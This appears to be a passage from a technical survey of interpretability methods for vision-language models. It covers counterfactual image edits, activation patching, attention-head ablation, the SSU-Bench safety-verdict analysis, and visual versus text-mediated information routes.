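A more direct check compares the pixels of the original and edited images. *Uncovering Faithfulness Gaps in VLMs via Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing* (2026) uses a detector and a segmentation model to create a mask of the region that should change. An edit passes if colours, edges and local structure change enough inside the mask and very little outside it. The check partly allows for editors that shift the whole picture slightly.

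Newer editors can produce large sets of such images cheaply. *Distill the Visual Evidence, Not Just the Answer* (2026) prompted Qwen-Image-3.0 to make a single local change that would make a wrong multiple-choice option true. The editing succeeded for 4,396 of 5,079 samples (86.6%) and cost about 643 yuan in total. The success rate is close to the share of edits that Wang's group accepted, but the two rates may reflect different standards.

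Even a perfectly local edit needs a control, because damage anywhere in the image might change the answer. Vankadaru and DuTell (2026), in *Believing Is Seeing*, tested this on eleven open models with images that contain something unexpected, such as a pirate with an eagle on his shoulder instead of a parrot. They measured the logit of the answer that fits the image minus that of the expected answer. Blurring only the unexpected object lowered this difference by 0.59 to 1.91, while greying an equally large area elsewhere changed it by at most 0.13. Across the eleven models, editing the object with blur, noise or greying also had a larger effect than editing everything else in the image, except for greying in Gemma-3.

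Vankadaru and DuTell also found that the effect of an edit depends on the image's size when the edit is made. Three of their models shrink every image to 224 or 336 pixels a side. Blur or noise added to the full-size image had almost no effect on these models because shrinking removed most of it, but adding it after shrinking had a clear effect. A small repainted detail could disappear in the same way, so researchers should inspect edits at the resolution the model receives.

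### Layers in LLaVA-1.5 and InstructBLIP

Wang's group patched states from the original image into the run on the edited one. They tested LLaVA-1.5-7B and InstructBLIP-7B, which condenses the image into a small set of vectors before passing it to the language model. Patching image tokens mainly had an effect in layers 0 to 5. The researchers describe layers 6 to 15 as the stage where the models combine image and text. After layer 15, patching had an effect mostly at the question tokens. Information about objects reached the text earlier (roughly layers 5 to 10) than information about attributes and relations (roughly layers 9 to 15).

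They interpret the longer stretch of layers with effects at the question tokens as a sign that the models draw more on stored knowledge when they process text, but the experiment doesn't support this. The question was the same in both runs, so the states of its tokens could differ only because they had taken in information from the image. A late effect at those tokens shows only where the image information was by then.

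At the last token, the most influential attention block was in layer 16 of LLaVA and layer 13 of InstructBLIP. The most influential MLP came later, in layers 18 and 23 respectively. LLaVA's attention block falls within layers 14 to 18, where Golovanevsky's group had found most of that model's important heads using unedited pairs. The researchers also converted each block's output directly into vocabulary scores, a technique called the logit lens. In their examples, attention outputs corresponded to words such as "wood" or "ski", while MLP outputs corresponded to "yes" or "no". They conclude that attention gathers the evidence and the MLPs determine the answer. The patching results fit this account, but the logit lens only shows which words an output resembles.

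The choice of measure adds some uncertainty, because the score was the rise in the correct answer's raw logit, without subtracting the other answer's logit. A patch that raised the logits of "yes" and "no" by 2 each would score 2 without making either more likely relative to the other.

### Positive and negative heads

The second part of *V-SEAM* looks for individual attention heads that help or harm, and here the edited images play no role. The researchers ran the models on the original photographs and replaced the output $A_h$ of one head with the mean output of the other heads in its layer:

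$$\tilde{A}_h = \frac{1}{H-1}\sum_{h' \neq h} A_{h'}$$

They then measured how the probability of the correct answer changed. For each of the seven kinds of question, the positive heads are the ten whose replacement lowered this probability most on questions the model had answered correctly. The negative heads are the ten whose replacement raised it most on questions the model had got wrong.

The mean of the other heads' outputs is an odd substitute. The model applies a different learned matrix to each head's output before adding it to the residual stream, so one head's output may be meaningless in another's place. Averaging 31 largely unrelated vectors also produces a short vector, so the replacement is probably close to deleting the head.

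Wang's group report that questions of the same type usually share positive heads, while different types rely on different ones. In LLaVA the sharing was limited. Colour and material questions had three of their ten positive heads in common, the three kinds of object question also had three, and the two kinds of relation question had two. Negative heads were shared more widely. Heads 29.11, 30.11 and 31.11 (head 11 in layers 29, 30 and 31) were on the negative list for all seven kinds of question. A head's number within its layer is arbitrary, so three heads picked at random would share a number only about once in a thousand times. The coincidence is unexplained and could be an artefact of the implementation.

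The positive heads attended mostly to the relevant object. On questions about animals, LLaVA's positive heads placed 84% of their attention inside the object's bounding box, compared with 7% for the negative heads.

Wang's group describe the two sets as mutually exclusive, but in their full lists for InstructBLIP, four heads are among both the top ten positive and the top ten negative heads for colour. This would be expected of a head that strengthens whatever answer the model is already likely to give, which helps when that answer is right and harms when it is wrong.

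The researchers tested the heads by rescaling their outputs. They converted each head's effect into a weight $\lambda$ between 0 and 1, then multiplied the outputs of positive heads by $1 + \lambda$ and those of negative heads by $1 - \lambda$. This doubled the output of the strongest positive head, reduced that of the strongest negative head to zero, and left the weakest head on each list unchanged.

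| Change to the heads | LLaVA-1.5 accuracy (%) | InstructBLIP accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84.72 | 87.04 |
| Remove ten random heads | 84.57 | 87.29 |
| Remove ten positive heads | 82.34 | 82.26 |
| Remove ten negative heads | 88.51 | 90.85 |
| Rescale both kinds | 89.48 | 91.65 |

Removing the negative heads alone gave about four fifths of the improvement in both models. In LLaVA, rescaling helped most on relations (83.29 to 90.66) and least on objects (93.37 to 94.99). The object figures appear to leave out the questions about indoor items, on which LLaVA did worse. With those questions included, rescaling raised LLaVA's average from 83.57 to 89.05, a slightly larger gain than without them.

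The researchers chose and tested the heads on the same questions, which favours the method. But the second average still rose to 88.44 when they chose the heads using a random 20% of the questions, so overfitting probably explains little of the gain. The improvement was smaller on other benchmarks. LLaVA gained 0.8 to 1.8 percentage points on the three parts of POPE, and 1.1 to 1.9 points on open-ended questions from COCO-QA.

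Part of the POPE gain came from LLaVA answering "yes" more often. On POPE's questions about common objects, LLaVA's recall (the share of objects present that it reported) rose from 76.7% to 79.8%. The correct answer is "yes" for half of the questions, so the reported accuracies of 85.8% and 86.6% imply that accuracy on the "no" questions fell from about 94.9% to 93.4%. Better accuracy after rescaling therefore doesn't establish that these heads have the visual functions the researchers assign to them.

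### Pairs with identical pixels outside the edit

Dehghan Tarzjani and colleagues wanted to know where a VLM determines that a request is unsafe in the situation a picture shows. Their benchmark, SSU-Bench, has 57 text pairs and 60 image pairs. Each text pair keeps the image and changes one word of the request. With a picture of a railing at a cliff edge, the user asks to stand "behind" it or "beyond" it. Each image pair keeps the request and changes one region of the image, such as by adding a crack to a bicycle helmet or replacing a sweet on a child's saucer with a detergent pod. Two annotators checked that every image and every request was harmless by itself, so only the combination could be unsafe.

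The researchers generated the images for the image pairs and made the unsafe versions with a generative editor, which also altered pixels outside the intended region. To remove these changes, they blended the two images:

$$I_{\text{new}} = \alpha I_{\text{unsafe}} + (1-\alpha) I_{\text{safe}}$$

Here $\alpha$ is a mask that equals 1 over the edited region, falls smoothly to 0 in a narrow band around it, and is 0 everywhere else. Outside the mask, the new unsafe image has exactly the same pixels as the safe image. The masks cover 0.36% to 17.6% of the image, with a median of 2.65%.

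The models had to answer "Yes" if the combination was safe and "No" if it was unsafe. Each image pair also came with a perception question, such as "Is the helmet cracked?" Qwen2.5-VL-32B, InternVL3-8B and Gemma-3-12B answered the perception question correctly for both images in 48 to 51 of the 60 pairs, but judged the safety of both images correctly in only 28, 15 and 23 pairs, respectively. The three models judged unsafe images to be safe in 78 cases, and in 61 of these the model identified the hazard correctly when asked the perception question.

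### Three stages and the handoff layer

Dehghan Tarzjani's group traced the model's verdict by patching states from the safe run into the unsafe run and measuring how much the probability of "safe" recovered. They used only pairs that the model had judged correctly.

In the early layers, the visual tokens of the edited region carried much of the verdict. In the middle layers, the text after the image carried it, and patching all of this text together recovered 0.59 to 0.94 at the best layer. The verdict then reached the final token. Patching that token recovered 0.01 to 0.03 on average before a certain layer and 0.91 to 0.96 from that layer on.

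The researchers define the handoff layer as the first layer where this average exceeds one half. The transition is sharp in individual cases as well as on average. In 153 of 160 text and image pairs, the final token's recovery first passed one half within one layer of the model's handoff layer.

The table shows the average recovery from patching different groups of visual tokens in the layers before the handoff.

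| | Qwen2.5-VL-32B | InternVL3-8B | Gemma-3-12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of visual tokens in the edited region (median) | 3.8% | 4.3% | 6.1% |
| Recovery from the edited region | 0.57 | 0.34 | 0.40 |
| Recovery from as many random tokens elsewhere | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.02 |
| Recovery from all tokens outside the region | 0.30 | 0.42 | 0.32 |
| Recovery from all visual tokens | 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.79 |

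The comparison with random tokens shows that patching just any few dozen visual tokens would not have the same effect. The pattern also held in the newer models Gemma-4-26B and Muse-Glimmer-30B, where patching the edited region recovered 0.34, compared with 0.08 and 0.02 for random tokens.

In the three main models, the handoff came at 54 to 70% of the model's depth. Vankadaru and DuTell found a similar range on a different task by patching between an image and an edited copy of it. In eleven models, including some with very different designs such as Llama 3.2 Vision, the decisive information moved from the image positions to the answer position at 53 to 74% of depth.

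### A direction for the verdict

Dehghan Tarzjani's group next asked what the final token holds at the handoff layer. For each pair they subtracted the final token's state in the unsafe run from its state in the safe run, and they averaged the differences over $N$ pairs:

$$\Delta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(h_i^{\text{safe}} - h_i^{\text{unsafe}}\right)$$

The direction tested on each pair was averaged over the other pairs. Adding $\Delta$ to the final token in an unsafe run had about the same effect as patching in the safe state, while random directions of the same length recovered at most 5% of the gap.

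A direction estimated from image pairs also changed the verdicts of text pairs, and vice versa. The two inputs of a text pair share one image, so the common direction is unlikely to encode what a picture shows. It also doesn't simply encode the word "Yes". Removing it from the five layers around the handoff left at most 28% of the gap between the safe and unsafe verdicts, whereas removing the output layer's "Yes" minus "No" direction left at least 98%.

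A further test reversed the instruction so that "Yes" meant unsafe. Adding the original direction at the handoff layer still moved the verdict towards safe, which was now "No", in all 65 pairs for Qwen2.5-VL and in 45 of 47 for Gemma-3. InternVL3 rarely followed the reversed instruction, so the test can't show whether the same holds for that model.

The answers to the perception questions arrive at about the same depth but follow a different direction. The handoff layer therefore marks the depth at which an answer arrives, not a part of the network devoted to safety.

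The direction and the edited region together helped explain the missed hazards. In pairs where a model had perceived the hazard but judged both images safe, the edited region's states differed as much as they did in correctly judged pairs. The states at the text after the image differed only 9 to 20% as much when the model had to judge safety, but 75 to 85% as much when it had to answer the perception question. The difference was thus lost between the image and the text.

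To repair that step, the researchers multiplied the attention weights from this text to selected visual tokens by 32. They chose the 10% of tokens that would push the text furthest towards "unsafe". This recovered 32 of 59 missed hazards, compared with about 14 when they boosted attention to random tokens. It also made the models reject 15 of 142 safe images they had previously accepted. Lowering the threshold for calling an image unsafe produced a similar number of false alarms (12) but recovered only 18 hazards.

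### Two tests of the altered input

Dehghan Tarzjani's group also repeated the patching after altering the input with noise or with the original generative edits, which made stray changes outside the region. The verdict reached the final token at nearly the same layers each time.

| Altered input and direction of the patch | Qwen2.5-VL-32B | InternVL3-8B | Gemma-3-12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel-local edit, safe into unsafe | 44 | 18 | 26 |
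| Pixel-local edit, unsafe into safe | 45 | 20 | 25 |
| Original generative edit, safe into unsafe | 44 | 18 | 26 |
| Noise, where it changed the verdict | 45 | 19 | 24 |

With the generative edits, the edited region recovered 0.50, 0.36 and 0.35, close to the values for the pixel-local pairs, and the verdict directions from the two versions were almost identical (cosine similarity of at least 0.998). The editor's stray changes evidently had little effect on these measurements. However, the result covers only one editor and images that the researchers had already screened, so studies of single heads or of subtler properties may still need pixel-local blending.

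The noise test used three random draws of noise for each pair, with a standard deviation three times that of the visual tokens. The noise changed the verdict to "safe" in only 28 of 66 pairs, and in only 62 of 198 runs. The median change in the logit difference was 2.7 to 5.6, while replacing the unsafe image with the safe one changed it by 7.1 to 17.4.

In the 62 successful runs, the researchers restored states from the run without noise. The handoff layers were within two layers of those from the main experiment. They were within one layer of those found by patching states from the unsafe run into the safe one, which is a fairer comparison because both interventions move the verdict towards "unsafe".

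### Why noise agreed here and disagreed on BLIP

In BLIP, corruption with noise highlighted the last MLP layer, while corruption with image pairs highlighted the middle MLP layers. The experiments differ in at least four ways that could explain why the results from the two kinds of corruption differed in BLIP but agreed on SSU-Bench.

| | Experiments on BLIP | Experiment on SSU-Bench |
|---|---|---|
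| Noise | Multiplies the image embeddings by random factors with a standard deviation of 5, with one draw for all patches (Palit and colleagues) | Adds separate random values to each token, three times the tokens' standard deviation |
| Runs kept | No requirement that the noise change the answer | Only runs where the noise changed the verdict |
| States patched | One layer or block at one question token | The full state of the final token or of a region |
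| Entry of the image | In every layer of the question encoder | Once, before the first layer of the language model |

One possible explanation is that the noise differs in strength. A factor with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 5 typically changes an embedding by about five times the embedding's own size, compared with roughly three times on SSU-Bench. Stronger noise is more likely to leave the later layers unable to use a restored state. But the difference is modest, and the two kinds of noise aren't directly comparable.

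Filtering could also matter. Keeping only the runs that flip avoids the erratic recovery values that come with a small gap, but it may select the cases where noise happened to act like a meaningful change. Unstable ratios can't fully explain the BLIP results, because Golovanevsky and colleagues compared the two corruptions using raw changes in probability.

The most important difference may be which states are patched. Patching the final token does little in the first layers and must restore the answer fully after the last one, so recovery has to rise from about 0 to 1 under any corruption, and only the layer where it rises can vary. Recovery from patching the output of a single MLP block doesn't have to follow this pattern. The constraint on final-token patching may also explain why unmatched photographs gave nearly the same handoff layers in most models.

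Noise and image pairs agreed less closely on the edited region, a more specific measure. The region recovered 0.43, 0.39 and 0.60 in the three models with noise, compared with 0.57, 0.34 and 0.40 with image pairs. Random tokens recovered up to 0.14 with noise, compared with 0.02 with image pairs. Dehghan Tarzjani's group didn't compare single blocks under noise and image pairs, so it is unclear whether the kind of disagreement seen in BLIP would also appear in their models.

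The fourth possible explanation is architecture, since BLIP still receives input from the corrupted image after a patch, while the models tested on SSU-Bench receive the image only once. Architecture is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because Golovanevsky and colleagues report the same disagreement in LLaVA-1.5, which also receives the image only once. They found that image pairs highlighted early and middle MLP layers, while noise highlighted only the last. Li's group found effects in LLaVA-1.5's middle layers after adding noise, but they restored whole groups of tokens, which again suggests that the choice of patched states matters.

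The task may also contribute to the disagreement. Noise removes the competing image, so a patch can restore an answer that it couldn't have changed if a second real picture had been used instead. *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models* reports such a case for object recognition, where the text states normally have little influence. The safety verdict normally passes through the text, so this kind of disagreement is less likely there.

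No study has separated these explanations. A first step could be to patch single MLP blocks in Qwen2.5-VL with both kinds of corruption, or to repeat the BLIP experiment with weaker noise and only the runs that flip. If the disagreement disappeared in the repeated experiment, BLIP's architecture could not be the main cause.

### What an exact edit still changes

Pixel-local blending makes two images identical outside the mask, but the vision encoder still spreads the change to other visual tokens. On SSU-Bench, tokens entirely outside the edited region recovered 0.30 to 0.42 of the verdict gap when patched jointly. In InternVL3, they recovered more than the tokens inside the region. Because the pixels outside the region were identical, any difference in those tokens at the language model's input must have come from the encoder.

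The random-token control hides this spread because a small random sample can recover little even when the tokens it comes from jointly carry a good deal of information. In Qwen2.5-VL, the edited region contains about 4% of the visual tokens. If the information outside the region were spread evenly, a random sample of the same size would recover about 4% of 0.30, or 0.012, which is close to the measured 0.02. Per token, the edited region still recovers roughly 20 to 50 times as much as the rest of the image.

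Tokens for plain background may be especially likely to hold information from elsewhere in the image. According to *Vision Transformers Need Separated Local and Global Information Processing* (2026), patches on nearly uniform areas can carry information about the class of the whole image instead of their own content. The token for a patch of sky could therefore change when someone repaints the dog below it.

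Other evidence suggests that most of the information a model needs about an object stays in that object's tokens. *Mechanisms of Object Localization in Vision-Language Models* (2026) replaced groups of visual tokens with an average embedding before the language model processed them. The groups were the object's tokens, tokens thought to hold global information, and random tokens. All three models relied on the object's tokens to name and locate it, and the paper concludes that the essential information lies within the object's boundaries. This is compatible with the SSU-Bench result, since the object's tokens can be necessary even if other tokens hold a weaker copy of the information.

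Information from the edited region keeps spreading inside the language model. In Qwen2.5-VL and InternVL3, later visual tokens can attend to those from the edited region, and in Gemma-3 earlier ones can too. The problem is more basic in InstructBLIP, because each vector it passes to the language model can draw on the entire image. A local edit can therefore change all of them, and no subset corresponds to the repainted object.

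An exact edit also doesn't isolate a single concept within its region. When a traffic light turns from green to red, both the colour and the position of the lit lamp change. Patching the region transfers both changes, so it can't show which one led the model to answer that crossing was unsafe. To separate them, a researcher would need further image pairs, such as a red and a green light with the lit lamp in the same position.

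## Routes a model uses and routes it can fall back on

On SSU-Bench, the safety verdict moved from the edited region to the text after the image, and then to the final token. This is a text-mediated route, in which the question's tokens attend to the visual tokens and pass the information on. In a direct route, the final token attends to the visual tokens itself. Two studies of LLaVA from late 2024, which used other kinds of question, came to opposite conclusions about which route the model takes.

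### Conflicting results on LLaVA

Neo, Ong and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models*, found evidence for the direct route in LLaVA-1.5-7B. They first looked for the visual tokens that hold information about an object. In photographs with one small object of interest, they replaced some visual tokens with an average token and checked whether the model still mentioned the object when it described the picture. They used only photographs where the model missed the object once noise covered it, so that the model couldn't guess the object from the scene. Replacing the object's own tokens and their immediate neighbours (33 tokens on average) removed the object from 72% of the descriptions that had mentioned it, compared with 2% when they replaced 40 random tokens.

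This shows where the information enters the language model but not which route it takes from there. To find the route, Neo's group used attention knockout on 100 questions such as "What is on the bed?", with the model's reply already begun as "It is a". When they blocked the final token's attention to the object's tokens and their neighbours in layers 15 to 24, the model kept 82% of its performance, compared with 67% when they blocked it in every layer. They conclude that the model extracts object information directly from the visual tokens in the middle and late layers.

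The losses are evidence that the model uses a direct route, but it still answered about two thirds of the questions without that route. It must have gotten information about the object some other way, perhaps from the question's tokens or from visual tokens farther away. Neo's group did not cut the question off from the image, which would have tested the text-mediated route.

In the 13-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5, Zhang and colleagues found that blocking the question's tokens from reading the image hurt performance far more than blocking the final token from reading it. They then blocked the question's access to two groups of visual tokens separately. Blocking the tokens outside the objects mentioned in the question accounted for most of the loss in the lowest layers, while blocking the tokens on those objects accounted for most of the smaller loss around layer 10. The question's tokens seem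 to take in the whole scene first and the relevant objects a little later. Zhang's group also deleted all the visual tokens from the last 20 layers of a LLaVA-1.6 model, which made it run about 40% faster with no change in accuracy.

Part of the disagreement may come from the questions. Three of the six question types in Zhang's study name the possible answers ("wood or metal?"), whereas Neo's questions leave them open. Zhang's group saw direct flow for only one type, and it was slight. That type was open and asked which part of the image something was in, but another open type showed no direct flow.

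Kaduri, Bagon and Dekel (2024), in *What's in the Image?*, blocked a model's generated tokens from attending to the visual tokens, so that image information could reach them only through the tokens of the user's request. The model still wrote descriptive answers, and they concluded that models compress high-level information about the image into the request tokens.

Patching also gives evidence for the text-mediated route. In *Linear Mechanisms for Spatiotemporal Reasoning in Vision Language Models*, Kang, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked whether one object was to the left or right of another and swapped states between photographs and their mirror images. Swapping the visual tokens changed the answer only in the early layers, while swapping all the text tokens changed it from the middle layers on. The text tokens included the final one, so their effect had to be complete by the last layer.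 Swapping only the words that name the objects was more informative, and it changed the answer in a narrow band of middle layers.

They also estimated the vector that each position in a picture contributes to the model's state at the word naming an object, and added these vectors to make the model treat objects as being somewhere else. Across 11 models, this reversed a median of just under 65% of the answers, compared with 29.5% for random vectors of the same length. So information about where objects are passes through the words that name them, at least for questions about left and right.

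### Three interventions on the same questions

These studies differ in model, question and method at once. In *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models*, Salazar and colleagues instead applied several methods to the same questions, mainly with Qwen3-VL-4B. The questions asked what an object was (recognition), where it was relative to another object (relations), or where it was in the picture (localisation). Each kind had a synthetic version, with one or two coloured shapes on a white background, and a natural version from existing datasets. For natural recognition, they reused the questions from Neo's group and again began the model's reply with "It is a".

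Their main method, paired patching, used two images with different correct answers to the same question. For images of shapes, they changed only the property relevant to the question. For natural images, they either mirrored the picture to swap left and right or used a photograph of a different object. They kept only pairs where the model had answered correctly for both images. They then ran the model on one image while replacing the states of the question's tokens in every layer with those from its run on the other image. This left the visual tokens supporting one answer and the question's states supporting the other.

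They also copied the question's states from an ordinary run into a run on random pixels, where the image no longer favoured any answer. Finally, they used knockout in every layer to block either the final token or the question's tokens from reading the visual tokens. The last two columns of the table show the resulting changes in accuracy, in percentage points.

| Questions | Answers that follow the text states in paired patching (%) | Accuracy with text states and a noise image (%) | Final token cut off from the image | Question cut off from the image |
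|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognition, shapes | 0.0 | 100.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Recognition, natural | 3.3 | 81.9 | +1.4 | −2.7 |
| Relations, shapes | 98.0 | 100.0 | 0.0 | −10.5 |
| Relations, natural | 91.4 | 94.9 | −1.5 | −34.9 |
| Localisation, shapes | 0.0 | 100.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Localisation, natural | 89.9 | 95.8 | +3.6 | −18.3 |

In natural recognition, the answer followed the image in 59 of 61 pairs (96.7%), even though all the question's states came from the other run. For spatial relations, the answer followed the question's states in 91.4% of 959 pairs. Patching one layer at a time showed the same difference between the tasks. In recognition, replacing the visual tokens had a strong effect throughout the network, while replacing the question's states had no effect at any layer. In relations, the effect moved from the visual tokens to the question's tokens and then to the final token,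 the same order as on SSU-Bench.

The division also held in larger models. In the 8- and 32-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3-VL, natural recognition followed the image in every pair, and natural relations followed the text in about 99% of pairs. The division was least consistent for relations between shapes in the 8-billion-parameter model, where 79.5% followed the text.

With a noise image, the question's states led to the right object in 81.9% of cases, even though they had almost no influence on recognition in the paired test. Plain black and white images gave a higher figure, as noted earlier, so the noise itself probably caused some of the remaining errors. The kind of image hardly affected localisation.

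Knockout gave a third result. Cutting the final token off from the image didn't lower recognition accuracy, even though paired patching had indicated that the model used the direct route for recognition. Salazar and colleagues conclude that the model normally uses the direct route for this task and falls back on the text when an intervention disables that route. If so, a knockout experiment can show what a model is able to do rather than what it normally does, which would help explain why the earlier studies disagreed.

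Chat models insert markers between the question and the final token, and Salazar's group neither patched nor blocked them. Information from the image can pass through a marker to the final token, so their "direct" route covers everything that bypasses the words of the question. This matters because Golovanevsky's group had found that attention heads in LLaVA-1.5 had much larger effects at one of these markers than at the words of the correct option. Salazar and colleagues mention the markers as a possible reason why blocking the final token's access to the question had so little effect in Qwen3-VL-4B (at most 1.6 points lost on any task).

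The 100% accuracy for shape localisation under noise is calculated by comparing only the four permitted positions. The model's actual answer was almost always "center", which kept the recovery in probability at 0.08. Even with the original pictures, its first choice was "center" for 184 of the 400 images, "left" for 108 and "right" for 108. The 184 were presumably the images with the shape at the top or bottom, where it is centred horizontally. With noise and the restored text states, the first choice was "center" for 399 images. Restoring the states therefore almost never brought back an original answer of "left" or "right".

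The question's states therefore contained enough information to rank the positions but not enough to reproduce the model's answers. When the prompt listed the four positions, recovery rose to 0.80.

### A fixed sum can produce the same pattern

Talk of a fallback suggests that the model switches from one route to another when the first one fails. But a model that never switches could give the same results. Suppose a model has to decide between "dog" and "cat", and evidence of +1 favours "dog" while −1 favours "cat". It always combines the two routes in the same way:

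$$\text{score} = 3 \times \text{image evidence} + 1 \times \text{text evidence}$$

Here the text evidence is the information from the picture that has reached the question's tokens. The model answers "dog" if the score is positive and "cat" if it is negative.

| Experiment | Image evidence | Text evidence | Score | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary run on a dog | +1 | +1 | 4 | dog |
| Cat picture with text states from the dog | −1 | +1 | −2 | cat |
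| Blank picture with text states from the dog | 0 | +1 | 1 | dog |
| Dog picture with the direct route blocked | 0 | +1 | 1 | dog |
| Dog picture with the text-mediated route blocked | +1 | 0 | 3 | dog |

The text supplies a quarter of the score in every ordinary run. A test with conflicting evidence misses this contribution because the answer follows the picture every time. When the picture is blank, the same text evidence is enough for the right answer, and blocking either route does no harm, as in an OR gate. The model isn't rerouting anything in these cases, since the text was already contributing.

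Whether a graded measure reveals the text's contribution depends on the measure. In the invented model, copying the dog's text states into the cat run raises the logit difference from −4 to −2, a quarter of the way to 4, so the recovery is 0.25. Salazar's group measured recovery in probability instead. The same copying raises the probability of "dog" only from 0.02 to 0.12, a recovery of about 0.10.

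If the model is more certain, with weights of 9 and 3 instead of 3 and 1, the recovery in logit difference is still 0.25, but the recovery in probability falls below 0.003, which would look like zero on a chart. With a blank picture, the same text states give "dog" a probability of 0.95. A route with a constant share of the influence can therefore appear to do nothing in one experiment and nearly everything in the other.

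This doesn't show that Qwen3-VL works like a fixed sum. Real models sometimes compensate for damage, and the paper cites earlier work on text-only models in which backup components partly took over from ones that researchers had removed. In a fixed sum, replacing the cat's text states with the dog's raises the logit difference by the same amount whether the picture is a photograph or noise. If the model switches routes, the replacement should have a larger effect with noise. Comparing logit differences from the paired test and the noise test on the same images would help to tell the two explanations apart.

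There is also evidence that the language model can act as a backup source of spatial information. *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision-Language Models* finds that the order of objects in a picture comes mainly from the vision encoder's output. The language model builds its own representation of the order at the objects' tokens, but this contributes little unless the encoder's signal is degraded or missing. Both sources act on the visual tokens, so a backup doesn't have to pass through the question.

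### When the question or the picture changes the route

Salazar's group found that the route for recognition depended on whether the prompt listed the possible answers. With an open question, patching the question's states had no effect. When the prompt ended with an instruction such as "Answer only with circle, square, star, triangle", patching the same kind of states in the middle layers changed many answers. Accuracy was about the same with both prompts, so difficulty alone doesn't explain the difference.

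A plausible reason is that the model can compare the listed words with the image. At the token for "star", it can store whether the picture shows a star, and at the final token it can then find the option that matches. An open question has no option tokens where the model can store the answer this way. In natural recognition, listing the options also raised accuracy with a noise image from 81.9% to 99.3%. This fits the account, although a list of options makes any question easier to answer from incomplete information.

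Rewording the question without adding options made little difference to how often answers followed the text states. Across four wordings, the share that did was between 86.5% and 98% for relations between shapes, between 83.7% and 93.5% for localisation in natural images, and always 0% for recognition of shapes. The effect of listing options is therefore unlikely to come from a general sensitivity to phrasing.

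Differences in prompt format partly reconcile the LLaVA studies. Zhang's group found text-mediated flow in questions with listed options, while Neo's group found direct flow in open questions. But Zhang's group also found text-mediated flow in open questions, which prompt format doesn't explain. For some of those questions, the need to relate several objects may matter more than the format, as it does in Salazar's relation questions.

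In localisation, Qwen3-VL-4B's answer always followed the image when the picture showed a single shape, but it followed the text states in 89.9% of natural pairs. Salazar and colleagues suggest that this is because natural scenes contain distractors, so the model has to find the named object before it can say where it is. This agrees with the finding by Kang, Chen and colleagues that the names of objects carry their positions. The model doesn't need a name to find a single shape on a white background.

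However, the two kinds of pair also differ in other ways. The synthetic pairs moved a shape between four positions, while the natural ones used only left and right. The synthetic question was also so ambiguous that the model answered "center" nearly half the time. The switch also appeared in InternVL3.5-4B, but not in LLaVA-1.5-7B, where the text-mediated route appeared for both shapes and natural images.

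Answering a single question can also take more than one step. *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding* reports an experiment in which Qwen2-VL-7B saw three coloured squares and had to name the colour of the one beside a given square. The researchers replaced the final token's state with its state from another run, which had other colours and a different direction in the question. Doing this before layer 20 changed nothing. In layers 20 to 22, it made the model name the colour in the original picture at the position of the other run's answer. From layer 23 on, the model named the colour from the other picture. The final token evidently receives a position first and uses it to fetch a colour. The experiment patched only the final token, so it can't show whether the colour came from the visual tokens or from the question's tokens, but it does show that position and colour can arrive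 separately. Asking which route a whole question uses may therefore be too coarse.

### Does paired patching show what a model normally uses?

According to Salazar and colleagues, knockout tests whether a route is necessary, and patching with a noise image tests whether the text-mediated route is sufficient. They argue that paired patching identifies the route the model ordinarily uses.

That last claim is too strong. In an ordinary run, the visual tokens and the question's states come from the same picture and support the same answer. Paired patching combines visual tokens from one run with question states from another, a combination that no ordinary input produces, and shows which source determines the answer when they conflict. In the invented model, the visual tokens always determine the answer in a conflict, but the question's states still contribute whenever the two agree. Noise and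 paired images both create artificial conditions, and the paired condition is more realistic only in that each half comes from a real picture.

This problem arose in practice with LLaVA-1.5-7B. Paired patching pointed to the direct route for recognition in this model too. But when Salazar's group kept the question's tokens from attending to the image, accuracy on shapes fell from 100% to 24.5%, the same as without an image. Keeping the final token from attending to the image lowered accuracy by only half a percentage point. From knockout alone, one would conclude that the model relied almost entirely on the text-mediated route.

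Both results could be correct if the question's tokens carry information that is the same for both pictures. The pictures in each pair differed in shape but not in colour or position. The question's tokens might encode where the shape is, and the final token might use that position to find the shape and identify it. Swapping the question's states would then change nothing, because the position is the same in both runs, while cutting the question off from the image would remove the position and make the shape impossible to find. Alternatively, the knockout may have produced states so unusual that later layers couldn't use them. Pairs that differ in both shape and position would help to decide between these explanations.

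Paired patching is more convincing when it finds an effect than when it finds none. If the question's states determine the answer in more than 90% of pairs, even though the intact image supports the opposite answer, they must have considerable influence. The model may still use other routes besides the text. For relations between shapes, 98% of the answers followed the text, but cutting the question off from the image lowered accuracy by only 10.5 points. For natural relations, it lowered accuracy by 34.9 points, from 85.1% to about 50%. That is still well above the 26.4% the model reached without an image, so some of the information must have come through the direct route or the markers.

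A better test of ordinary use would leave the picture intact and remove only the image information that has reached the text. For example, a researcher could run the question with a blank image, copy the question's states into the run on the photograph, and measure the fall in the logit difference. In the invented model, the logit difference would fall from 4 to 3, which would show the text's contribution without creating a conflict. The knockout that separates the question from the image comes close to this test, but Salazar's group reported its effect on accuracy, which wouldn't change if the logit difference fell from 4 to 3.

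### Swapping the picture while the model reasons

Many recent models write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer, and this text can also hold visual information. It often includes statements such as "let me check the figure again". *Are VLMs Seeing or Just Saying?* (Shi, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such statements lead a model to use the image again.

One study let a model reason about a picture until it reached an answer. It then replaced the picture with a similar one that called for a different answer, added a sentence such as "Wait, let me check the image again" to the model's reasoning, and let the model continue. A model that re-examined the picture should detect that its earlier reasoning no longer fits. The 800 picture pairs came from four benchmarks of mathematical and expert-level questions. Annotators made the second picture in each pair with an image generator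 and kept its resolution the same, so the number of visual tokens didn't change.

Qwen3-VL-235B-Thinking, the largest model tested, had an accuracy of 88.8% in normal use and 34.1% after the swap. When the model saw each version of the pictures alone, its accuracy on the two differed by only 4.4 points, so the new pictures were not much harder. All 15 models lost accuracy, and the "thinking" versions, which are trained to reason at length, usually lost more than the "instruct" versions.

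| Model | Loss, instruct version (points) | Loss, thinking version (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 22.5 | 39.4 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 17.9 | 48.3 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 19.9 | 54.6 |
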